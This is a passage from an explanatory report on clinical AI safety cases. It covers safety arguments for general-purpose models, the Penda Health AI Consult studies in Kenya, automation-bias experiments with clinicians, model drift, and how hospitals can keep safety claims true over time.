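AMLAS starts from a known task and its hazards, but the maker of a general-purpose language model does not know whether a customer will use it to write discharge letters or advertisements. The maker therefore cannot list clinical hazards or derive requirements from them.

Makers therefore tend to argue about capabilities instead. In the pattern that Habli and colleagues adapt from earlier work, the top claim is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. For each dangerous capability, the maker argues either that the model cannot cause such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The evidence comes from evaluations, independent audits and red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. For example, the British and American AI safety institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, for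 its abilities in biology, hacking and software development and for how well its safeguards resisted attack.

Such tests can support a claim that a model is unlikely to help someone build a weapon, but they do not show whether it will leave a penicillin allergy out of a discharge letter. The company that builds the letter-writing product has to make the safety argument for the letters, starting with the hazards of a wrong one. It might require that each letter include every allergy in the patient's record, and test this on several thousand records. Many products also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and supplies them to the model. Habli and colleagues suggest justifying the retrieval part in the purpose-specific argument.

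The data stage is harder because a product company usually cannot inspect all the data used to train a general-purpose model, so it cannot easily argue that the data were accurate or balanced. It has to rely more on testing the finished product and on checks around the model, such as software that compares the letter with the allergy list. In 2025, Habli and colleagues described safety arguments for general-purpose models as at an early stage and lacking independent scrutiny.

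### Where the argument is weakest

Unwritten assumptions do the most damage. For example, the AI Clinician works in four-hour blocks, but doctors make decisions at irregular times. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), a simulated trial, found that models trained on fixed intervals adapt poorly when the timing is unpredictable. Standard tests on stored records cannot detect this problem if those records also use fixed intervals. If the safety case states the interval as an assumption, a reviewer can at least ask what happens when a doctor needs advice after 40 minutes.

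A deeper limitation of stored records is that they show what happened after the doses doctors chose, but not what would have happened after the doses the model recommends. Doctors also act on information that is never recorded. Suppose they give less fluid to patients who look well, and these patients survive more often. A model trained on records that omit how patients look could attribute their survival to the lower dose. Stored records can therefore show that a model recommends doses experts consider dangerous, but they are weak evidence that its other recommendations are good.

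Claims about staff are often the least certain. Suppose a hospital assumed that 1.9% of the retrained AI Clinician's recommendations would be unsafe and that its doctors would stop 83% of those, as doctors did in the simulation. Of 10,000 recommendations, 190 would be unsafe, and doctors would let about 32 of them through. They would also stop about 2,800 safe ones, sometimes because they reasonably preferred another dose.

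The hospital could present those 32 as the remaining risk, but doctors might be much less vigilant on a real ward. In the simulation, one recommendation in three was unsafe. If only 1.9% were unsafe, a doctor would see about 50 safe recommendations for every unsafe one and might stop checking. To support the claim, the hospital would have to test its doctors with unsafe advice as rare as it would be in practice, which would take far more than six patients per doctor.

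## Does a model's accuracy predict what happens to patients?

Supporters of product checks expect a more accurate model to leave patients better off. Advocates of system-level assurance expect a weaker link, because staff can catch a wrong output or ignore a right one. The evidence is thin because few studies track a model's output through to its effect on patients. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review of 4,609 published studies of language models in clinical medicine. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. Most experiments on diagnostic software, such as tools that read scans, stop at the clinician's decision.

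The fullest exception is a set of three studies from one chain of clinics in Kenya. Together, they cover an AI assistant's outputs, the clinicians' notes and the patients' health two weeks later.

### One assistant in 16 Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a year's internship, see most of the patients. In February 2024, Penda gave the officers AI Consult, which sends the patient's record, without names, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and returns advice. In version 1, the clinician pressed a button to request advice. Version 2, introduced in January 2025, checks the record in the background and shows a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge.

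| | Safety review | Quality study | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Period | July to September 2024 | January to April 2025 | April to July 2025 |
| Size | 1,469 consultations | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Comparison | None | Clinicians with and without the tool | Clinicians with and without the tool |
| Main measure | Quality of the advice and what clinicians did with it | Errors in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |

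*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a safety review in which a panel of Kenyan physicians read the clinician's first note, the tool's advice and the final note. The panel found that 1,455 of the 1,469 outputs (99%) fully or mostly followed local guidelines, but it also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8%), most often an unsuitable drug. Only 14 outputs failed the guideline check, so in at least 101 of the 115 consultations with harmful recommendations the output had passed it, and a buyer who saw only the 99% figure would not have known about them.

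Clinicians adopted 25 of the harmful recommendations fully and 42 partly, so 67 reached the final notes. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

The tool also corrected clinicians. The panel had safety concerns about the first note in 547 consultations (37%), and the tool's advice led clinicians to remove the risk fully in 67 of these and partly in 51. The paper's abstract describes all 118 as fully mitigated, contrary to its results. In one case, a clinician had diagnosed only a runny nose in a 25-year-old woman, and the tool pointed out that her blood results suggested anaemia.

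Agweyu and colleagues worry that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice. That comparison probably makes clinicians look more gullible than they were. When the researchers re-examined the 37 harmful outputs that the panel had rated as major concerns, many were judgement calls. In most, the tool had left something out, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's note. A clinician who changes nothing counts as following that kind of advice, but has to edit the note to follow helpful advice. In 62% of consultations, the advice led to no edits.

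The tool's accuracy is also hard to determine. Soon after the launch, Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of containing none. So either the outputs had changed by July or, more likely, the two groups of reviewers judged harm differently.

### Fewer errors in the notes

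*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied version 2 of the tool. Penda randomly gave it to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then rated the notes from 5,666 visits. From March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The reduction in treatment errors was about one for every 14 visits.

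These are large gains for a tool that costs a few cents per patient, but the raters saw only the notes. Clinicians who wrote fuller notes because of the tool's prompts could have scored better without treating anyone differently. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only moderately on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

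The most useful result for this debate comes from the first month, when Penda had trained its clinicians and switched the tool on but did little else to encourage its use. Treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert dropped from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group. It stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the software logged alerts without showing them.

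Penda got this improvement without moving to a more capable model. It can't all be attributed to coaching, though, because Penda also adjusted the prompts and made the software much faster during the first month.

### A trial that counted patients

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without version 2. Researchers who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of six family physicians then decided whose treatment had failed. Treatment had failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

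Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The difference probably reversed because some clinics had many more patients in one group than the other. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. If patients at the first clinic tended to be sicker, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was.

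The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect. The tool might prevent up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one extra failure.

The physicians on the panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases, so most of the potential improvement seems to be in how clinicians responded.

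### How both results can be true

In the safety review, harmful advice reached the notes, yet patients in the trial did no worse with the tool. The two studies tested different versions of the tool, which partly explains the difference, but both results could be true of a single version.

The safety review's figures imply that harmful advice reached the final note in about 46 of every 1,000 consultations, and that the tool reduced an existing risk in about 80. Suppose one in 20 of each decided whether treatment failed. The harmful advice would then cause about two failures per 1,000 patients and the good advice would prevent four, a net reduction of two. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 20 per 1,000 to 10, so it would almost certainly have missed an effect this small. The one-in-20 figure is invented, but the true one could well be low,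 since most coughs and fevers clear up whatever the clinician writes.

Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. Treating the young woman's anaemia might matter a lot to her over a year without affecting whether her cold got better. Some clinicians in the control group may also have used version 2 in the earlier study, which ended four days before the trial began. Korom and colleagues found that users learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared, so the control group may have given better care than usual.

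Supporters of product checks can fairly say that reviewers rated the tool's advice highly and that the trial found no sign of harm. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 27 hospital admissions and six deaths during the trial to the tool. Advocates of the systems view can say that good advice did not measurably improve patients' health, and that the tool made little difference until Penda worked on how staff used it. The trial does not show that the tool is either harmless or useless. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms, and cite simulations suggesting that detecting modest differences in deaths and admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

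### Can clinicians catch a wrong answer?

A model's errors would matter much less if clinicians reliably spotted bad advice. Researchers test whether clinicians do so by deliberately giving them wrong advice.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports how 457 American clinicians assessed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

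One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for this model highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. Clinicians with heatmaps still lost 9.1 percentage points of accuracy. The 2.3-point difference between them and clinicians without heatmaps was not significant. The study does not rule out a modest benefit from heatmaps, but they clearly did not solve the problem.

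The drop can be much steeper when people have learned to trust the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

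Experience gave readers more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), where the software marked aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without AI. Each group made only 30 such readings, so this is weak evidence that experts are unaffected by the software's false marks.

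Language models have the same effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians each worked through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians, who scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other half after adjustment. All the participants had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI critically, which did not prevent the lower scores. The training may have reduced the effect, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

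These results look much worse than those from the simulated sepsis ward, where doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses. One likely reason is that some outputs are easier to check than others. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. A doctor can compare a proposed dose with the blood pressure on the monitor, but a radiologist has no such quick check for a mark on a mammogram.

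Clinicians also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 American physicians access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, these physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and the others 74%, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians who worked without it. A supporter of product checks could conclude that the physicians limited the model's performance, and an advocate of the systems view could conclude that the model's score was a poor guide to what its users would achieve. The study supports both views, at least for written cases and the models of 2024.

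### Workload, warnings and silence

Ward staff are usually busier than people in experiments. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on people assessing pathology images with AI. Time pressure did not make them give in to wrong advice more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors more severe. The AI still improved performance overall, and may have offset some of the harm that time pressure does to unaided work. A busy department could therefore benefit more than a quiet one from an accurate tool, but also make more severe errors when the tool is wrong.

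The design of the screen can help physicians who use a model's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with the average accuracy rating that three other language models gave the advice. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone. The trial cannot separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light. If the light accounted for most of the improvement, the safeguard was largely a second check on the product, run while physicians were using it.

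Another approach is to have users record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. *MDEF-AI*, the evaluation framework for decision support, cites an experiment in which users relied less on AI when they had to do this.

Designers can also withhold some of the advice, which reduced automation bias in a 2023 study cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin. However, *MDEF-AI* proposes that clinicians tend to read the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is fine, which it calls "AI omission trust". Suppose software that finds 95% of lung nodules misses one and reports the scan as clear. The radiologist has no suggestion to question, and may look less carefully than usual. Requiring radiologists to record their own judgement would not help if the rule applied only to scans the software had flagged. Nobody has yet tested how common AI omission trust is.

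Sebin and Karaman Sebin also report a 2026 argument that a clinician's presence alone does not amount to oversight. The clinician also needs enough knowledge to judge the output, enough attention to spare, the authority to overrule it and a real opportunity to intervene. Clinical officers at Penda's clinics always had the authority to ignore the tool, but they sometimes lacked the opportunity to intervene. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes, and some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. By then, even a correct alert came too late to be useful, so Penda coached its staff to write notes during the visit.

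### Alerts and the work they create

Even a correct alert takes up a clinician's attention. In Penda's early tests, the tool showed red pop-ups too often when details of a patient's history were missing. The requests for more detail were reasonable, but meeting them all would have required clinicians to change how they took notes drastically, and clinicians tend to ignore alerts that appear too often. Penda relaxed the threshold, accepting less complete notes so that clinicians would give more attention to the remaining alerts. This change would have lowered the tool's score on a test that only counted how many missing details it flagged.

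Other problems had nothing to do with the quality of the advice. When a clinician acknowledged a red alert, the tool could check a note they had not finished and produce another red alert. At first the tool also showed nothing when it found no problem, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda added the green tick to show them they could carry on.

Doctors can also develop alert fatigue, the tendency to respond less as alerts accumulate, when using tools that work during a procedure. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 study in which doctors performing a sequence of colonoscopies became less responsive to software prompts pointing out possible growths. They also cite evidence that triaging alerts can reduce physicians' work while moving it elsewhere. If a pharmacist screens 100 alerts and passes on 20, the physicians' figures improve, but the hospital gains only if the pharmacist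 had time to spare.

Staff also use AI in ways nobody planned. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes radiologists who could read each examination with or without an AI-supported viewer. Some used the AI viewer to read the examinations it had tagged as normal, then switched to the other viewer for the rest, because meetings to discuss suspicious cases ran more smoothly when everyone's annotations were in the same software. As a result, the examinations read with AI were more likely to be normal from the start. A simple comparison would have been biased against one group, so the researchers had to change their analysis.

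A model's accuracy can depend on who is using it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* reports an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients using ultrasound equipment with built-in AI. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, because the angle and pressure of the probe changed the image the model received. Five patients are too few to estimate the range reliably, but a test on stored images would have missed the variation, because the model would have received the same images whoever was using it.

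### What incident reports can show

Reports from real use should show whether these problems reach patients. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 266 safety reports about devices that use machine learning, in which 16% of the reports described harm to someone, 9% described consequences for the delivery of care, and 4% described near misses. In a separate 2026 study, researchers found that 43 of 903 AI devices authorised by the FDA (4.8%) had been recalled.

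The 16% is a share of the reports that people chose to send, so it does not measure how often AI harms patients or how often its failures cause harm. To calculate a rate of harm, a researcher needs to know how many times staff used the devices and what share of harmful events they reported. For example, if staff used the devices four million times and reported every harmful event, 40 reports of harm would mean a rate of one in 100,000. If they used the devices 400,000 times and reported only one harmful event in ten, the same 40 reports would mean 400 harmful events, or a rate of one in 1,000.

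The recall figure is the share of products recalled, so a recall of software used in one hospital counts as much as a recall of software used in 1,000. A manufacturer may also recall a product before it hurts anyone, and newer devices have had less time to be recalled.

Reports are probably also better at capturing some kinds of failure than others. Jabin (2026), in *Why health information technology safety problems remain invisible*, argues that reporting systems suit distinct events with an obvious error. A crashed scanner is such an event. A laboratory result that reaches the doctor late, on a screen that nobody usually opens, may never strike anyone as an incident. If the patient then deteriorates, this may be recorded as the doctor's error. According to *MDEF-AI*, the same would happen after a false all-clear, because the software did nothing that an investigator would notice. Report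 counts may therefore understate the failures that worry advocates of the systems view, although missing reports cannot show how common those failures are.

### When the model itself makes the difference

In nearly all of the automation bias experiments, the trouble begins with a wrong output. A more accurate model would produce fewer of these, and clinicians would have fewer chances to be misled. The results of Jabbour and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how good a model has to be. Clinicians gained 2.9 points from the standard model and lost 11.3 from the biased one. If the AI behaved like the biased model in a fraction *p* of cases and like the standard model in the rest, clinicians would break even when

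2.9 × (1 − *p*) = 11.3 × *p*

which gives a *p* of about 0.20. So the AI would still help on average if fewer than one case in five got the biased treatment. The experiments in which 30% or 50% of the advice is wrong therefore say little about the average effect of a good product. They do show what may happen to the patients whose cases it gets wrong, and those could all belong to one group, such as people over 80.

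Good models improve clinicians' decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of explanation methods, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions, and adding explanations did not improve it significantly further. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025), an accurate model for spotting a collapsed lung made readers with different levels of experience agree more closely. Junior readers, who often see these X-rays first, improved most. Neither study followed the patients, but finding more collapsed lungs would probably help patients wherever treatment is available.

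Some failures are also plainly product faults. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe an algorithm, studied in 2019, that used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how much care they needed. It systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. Training ward staff would not have corrected the use of cost as the target, but a product check that compared the scores with actual illness would have exposed the problem. In Kenya, the tool read "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". The developer can fix that error once for all 16 clinics.

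A more accurate model therefore tends to lead to better decisions when other conditions stay the same. Accuracy predicts much less about how two hospitals using the same product will compare, because their staff can respond as differently as Penda's did in its first and second months. Nobody has shown how much accuracy or staff response affects patients' health, because the one large trial that measured health outcomes was too small to detect a modest effect.

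### A study that would settle the question

To compare the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the model and the care around it separately. For a deterioration alert, they could randomly assign wards to four groups:

| | Usual response to alerts | Strengthened response |
|---|---|---|
| **Current model** | Group A | Group B |
| **More accurate model** | Group C | Group D |

The strengthened response might be a nurse on each shift who is free to answer alerts and a doctor who must come within 15 minutes. If accuracy predicts outcomes regardless of setting, group C should do better than group A, and group D better than group B, by about the same amount. If the systems view is right, the better model should help mainly on wards with the strengthened response, and group B may well do better than group C. Both sides should write down their predictions before the study begins.

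The outcome has to be common enough for the study to detect a change in it. Suppose that 10% of patients would normally die or need intensive care, and that the better model reduces this to 8%. Detecting that change would take about 10,000 patients, by a standard rough formula with the same allowance for patients who share a clinician as in the Kenyan trial. If only 2% would normally have a bad outcome, detecting the same proportional reduction would take more than 50,000. Showing that the model's effect differs between the two kinds of ward takes about four times as many patients as showing an effect of the same size overall, so even at the 10% rate the study would need about 40,000.

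The researchers would also have to record each step between the output and the patient to find out where a benefit disappeared. Running both models silently on every ward, as Penda did with its control group, would show how accurate each was on the same patients. It would also give the number of uses, so the researchers could calculate a rate for any harm.

To measure automation bias, researchers would ask staff to record their own judgement before seeing the software's advice, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends. They should do this for only a small random sample of alerts, because committing to a judgement first makes people rely less on the software, and doing it every time would change the behaviour being measured.

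## How is a safety case kept true when the model or the hospital changes?

A safety case describes one version of a product, used by particular staff on particular wards. If a hospital writes one for its deterioration alert in January, then by December the maker may have released a new version, the laboratory may have new equipment, and half of the nurses who trained on the alert may have left. Some of the claims in the safety case may no longer be true, even though its text hasn't changed.

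### Which claims break

When the maker updates the model, the test results in the safety case describe software that the hospital no longer runs, so they may no longer support the claim that the model meets its performance requirements. Updates often improve performance, as *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* found in 2022 for two tuberculosis detection products. But the updates to these products arrived quickly, went out worldwide and could involve large changes to the neural network. A clinic that had chosen a cut-off score for the old version would need to check it again.

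An update can also change what the product does. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes scan-reading software that its developer updated 9 and 15 months into live monitoring. Accuracy improved slightly, but the software began to report new findings, such as skin thickening. A hazard log for the first version would have no entry for a false report of skin thickening.

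By one count, 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices have had software updates. This does not show how many models changed, because a new version may only fix a menu. In a separate analysis, fewer than 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported retraining on new data. A product can change while keeping its name, as *Version-to-Evidence Traceability in Prescription Digital Therapeutics* points out for software treatments. A safety case should therefore give the version number beside each piece of evidence. That is harder for a language model that runs on its maker's servers, because makers often do not disclose how they update such models, according to *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*.

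Patients and data can also change while the model stays the same. The test results then no longer reflect current conditions, so the claim that the model works in this hospital may fail. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* followed 26 X-ray machines in the care of one medical physics department and found between two and six versions of the machines' own software in use at any one time. In an earlier study, one of these software changes had caused a large rise in the number of recalls.

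Finally, staff can change how they use the AI, so the claim that they notice its alerts, check them and act may stop being true. At Penda's clinics in Kenya, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell by about half once managers started coaching. That share could presumably rise again if the coaching stopped, even if the model and the patients stayed the same.

### Four models that nobody changed

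*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) compares the performance of four clinical AI systems before and after a large healthcare organisation put them into use. System A predicted transfers to intensive care, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and D used scans to estimate the risk of a bad outcome within 30 days. The models and their thresholds stayed the same for the 18 to 24 months of the study. All the results come from re-analysing routine records and logs. Kopanitsa calls the work a "conceptual and methodological contribution" rather than a definitive evaluation of the four systems.

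The table gives each measure at validation, in the first six months of use and after that:

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, so high risk scores are too high and low ones are too low.

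Within six months, calibration had clearly worsened for systems A and B while AUROC had hardly moved, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would have seen little wrong. It is less clear that calibration worsened first for system D, whose AUROC fell by 0.03 in the same period. Some of the early decline may reflect the move from prepared test data to live data rather than any change in the hospital, but that would not explain why performance kept falling after six months.

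Calibration was worse in periods when more of the model's inputs, such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory results, were missing or late. Changes in patient demographics had little association with calibration. This suggests that hospitals should monitor their data feeds as closely as their patient mix. But these are only associations, and the monthly figures give about two dozen data points per system. The systems are also anonymous, so outsiders cannot check what else might have affected calibration.

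For systems A and B, Kopanitsa also had logs of how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts, and found no clear link between these rates and calibration. We can infer little from this about whether staff were using the alerts well. There is much less evidence on how staff's use of AI changes over the years than on model performance.

### A risk score for five million veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration uses the Care Assessment Needs score to estimate a veteran's risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) used the original formula to recalculate the scores of about 5.5 million veterans a year from 2016 to 2020. The tool went live in January 2019, so the scores for 2016 to 2018 are reconstructed.

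Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, the positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, though the AUROC stayed stable. The fall produced about 18,000 more false positives in the final year than the original error rate would have. Kolla and colleagues saw no significant drift before the pandemic.

Most of the fall has a simple explanation. The share of all veterans who went into hospital or died within 90 days dropped from 3.76% to 2.97%, but the score still flagged the top tenth. If it had kept catching the same share of these patients, its positive predictive value would have been

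18.3% × (2.97 ÷ 3.76) ≈ 14.5%

which is almost exactly what happened. The score had barely become worse at finding the patients it was meant to find. Some veterans may also have stayed away from hospitals during the pandemic without being any healthier, in which case a hospital admission no longer meant quite the same thing.

A safety case's claim that the score ranks patients well would have stayed true through these years, but a claim that 18 in every 100 flagged veterans would soon need hospital care or die would have become false, and any staffing plan based on it would have lost its basis. The health service also tracked how many high-risk veterans received palliative care. Among flagged veterans who had a palliative care visit, the share who neither went into hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61% in 2018 to 69% in 2020. Those visits may still have been worthwhile, but the "high-risk"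 group in the statistics had changed.

### Updating a model that has drifted

A hospital or manufacturer can retrain a model on newer data or recalibrate it, which corrects the predicted risks but usually doesn't change how patients are ranked. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarizes a study in which Davis and colleagues combined both methods on a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. They monitored the model over six years of routine data and updated it only when a statistical test indicated a need. With one retraining and two recalibrations, the model was better calibrated than a version retrained every year or one never updated, which overestimated the risk.

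Updating a model does not always restore its accuracy. *Emerging algorithmic bias* reports a similar approach for three models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, using data from 2014 to 2023. The readmission model needed six recalibrations, which restored both its calibration and its accuracy. The other two models needed six in total, which steadied their calibration but did not restore their accuracy.

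Frequent retraining can help too. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, a simulation on five years of real records, the AUROC of an unchanged model fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. With weekly retraining, it fell only from 0.851 to 0.838. Monthly retraining did about as well and would give a safety team far fewer new versions to check. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, retraining every six months raised the average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months did not improve it further. The unchanged model's AUROC was slightly higher in that simulation than in training, but its daily forecasts of how many beds the hospital would need became much worse.

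These studies are good evidence that updating can restore the accuracy of a model's predictions, but they did not measure whether patients did better. Each update also creates a new version that needs its own evidence. Retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model learns from new data but gets worse at something it used to do well, such as recognising a rare tumour on a scan.

### How long a hospital takes to notice

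Imagine a hospital that sees 20 true cases of deterioration a month. Its safety case claims that the alert catches 80% of them, but the true figure has dropped to 70%. The hospital wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. The number of cases it needs is roughly

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 109

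where 1.645 and 0.84 are the standard values for a one-sided 5% error rate and 80% power. At 20 cases a month, collecting 109 takes about five and a half months. In that time, the alert would miss about 33 patients instead of 22.

Even that is optimistic, because the calculation allows for only one test, at the end. A hospital that ran the same test every month would raise false alarms more often. Staff also have to find out which patients deteriorated, including those the alert missed. In Kopanitsa's study, it usually took one to three days to learn whether a patient had gone to intensive care, but up to two weeks to confirm sepsis and up to eight weeks to confirm an outpatient diagnosis.

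Hospitals could detect a drop in sensitivity sooner by pooling their data. Ten similar hospitals would together see 200 cases a month, so if sensitivity fell to 70% at all of them, they could detect the drop in a little over two weeks. Pooling suits faults in the model itself, which will probably affect every hospital that uses it.

Pooled results are slow to reveal a fault at one hospital. If sensitivity fell to 70% at only one of the ten hospitals, the pooled figure would drop from 80% to 79%, and detecting that would take about 10,000 cases, or more than four years. Even if the alert caught only half of the cases at that hospital, the pooled figure would be 77%, and the group would need nearly six months to notice. The hospital's own results would usually reveal such a large drop within a month, from just 20 cases. Each hospital should therefore keep looking at its own results as well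 as the pooled ones. Grouping the results by model version, type of equipment and patient group, such as women and men, would also help, because the average could otherwise hide a problem that affects only some cases, such as a fault in one scanner's software.

Good care can also make a good alert look bad when the alert is judged by outcomes. In the earlier example, an alert caught 40 of 50 deteriorating patients and raised 95 false alarms. Suppose nurses respond so well that 20 of those 40 never deteriorate. The records will then show 30 deteriorating patients, 20 of whom the alert caught. The alert's apparent sensitivity falls from 80% to 67%, and its apparent positive predictive value from 30% to 15%. A model retrained on these records would learn that patients like the 20 whom the nurses saved are at low risk. Kopanitsa calls this label feedback and recommends also tracking signals that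 appear before any treatment, such as missing inputs and changes in the spread of scores.

### Continuous assurance, step by step

Continuous assurance means checking the claims in a safety case for as long as the product is in use. The team starts with a claim and writes down an assumption that has to hold for the claim to be true. It then attaches a measure to the assumption, sets a trigger, names the person who must act, and decides how care will continue safely in the meantime. For the deterioration alert, with invented limits, the result might look like this:

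| Step | If the maker updates the model | If the data shift | If staff change how they use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The wards run version 3.1, which the hospital tested | Nurses enter vital signs before the model calculates a score | A nurse sees the patient within 15 minutes of an alert |
| Measure | Version number in the daily log | Share of scores with a vital sign missing | Share of alerts that a nurse answers in time |
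| Trigger | Any new number | Above 10% for a week | Below 75% for two weeks |
| Who acts | Clinical Safety Officer | Head of the records system | Ward manager |
| Fallback | Go back to version 3.1 while the new one runs silently | Nurses calculate a warning score by hand | Hourly rounds until the response rate recovers |

All three measures are available within a day, whereas a change in sensitivity could take months to confirm. But they are only indirect signs of danger. Missing vital-sign readings may turn out to be harmless, so the hospital should still check sensitivity once it knows what happened to the patients.

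As in the five-stage pathway to harm, the team should set its limits in advance, because people who have invested in a product can easily find reasons to wait another month. Palama, Kadiri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, likewise want hospitals to decide in advance who receives a worrying result and who has the authority to respond. Staff also need to practise the fallback, because a hospital cannot assume that nurses can still calculate a warning score by hand if they have not done so for two years.

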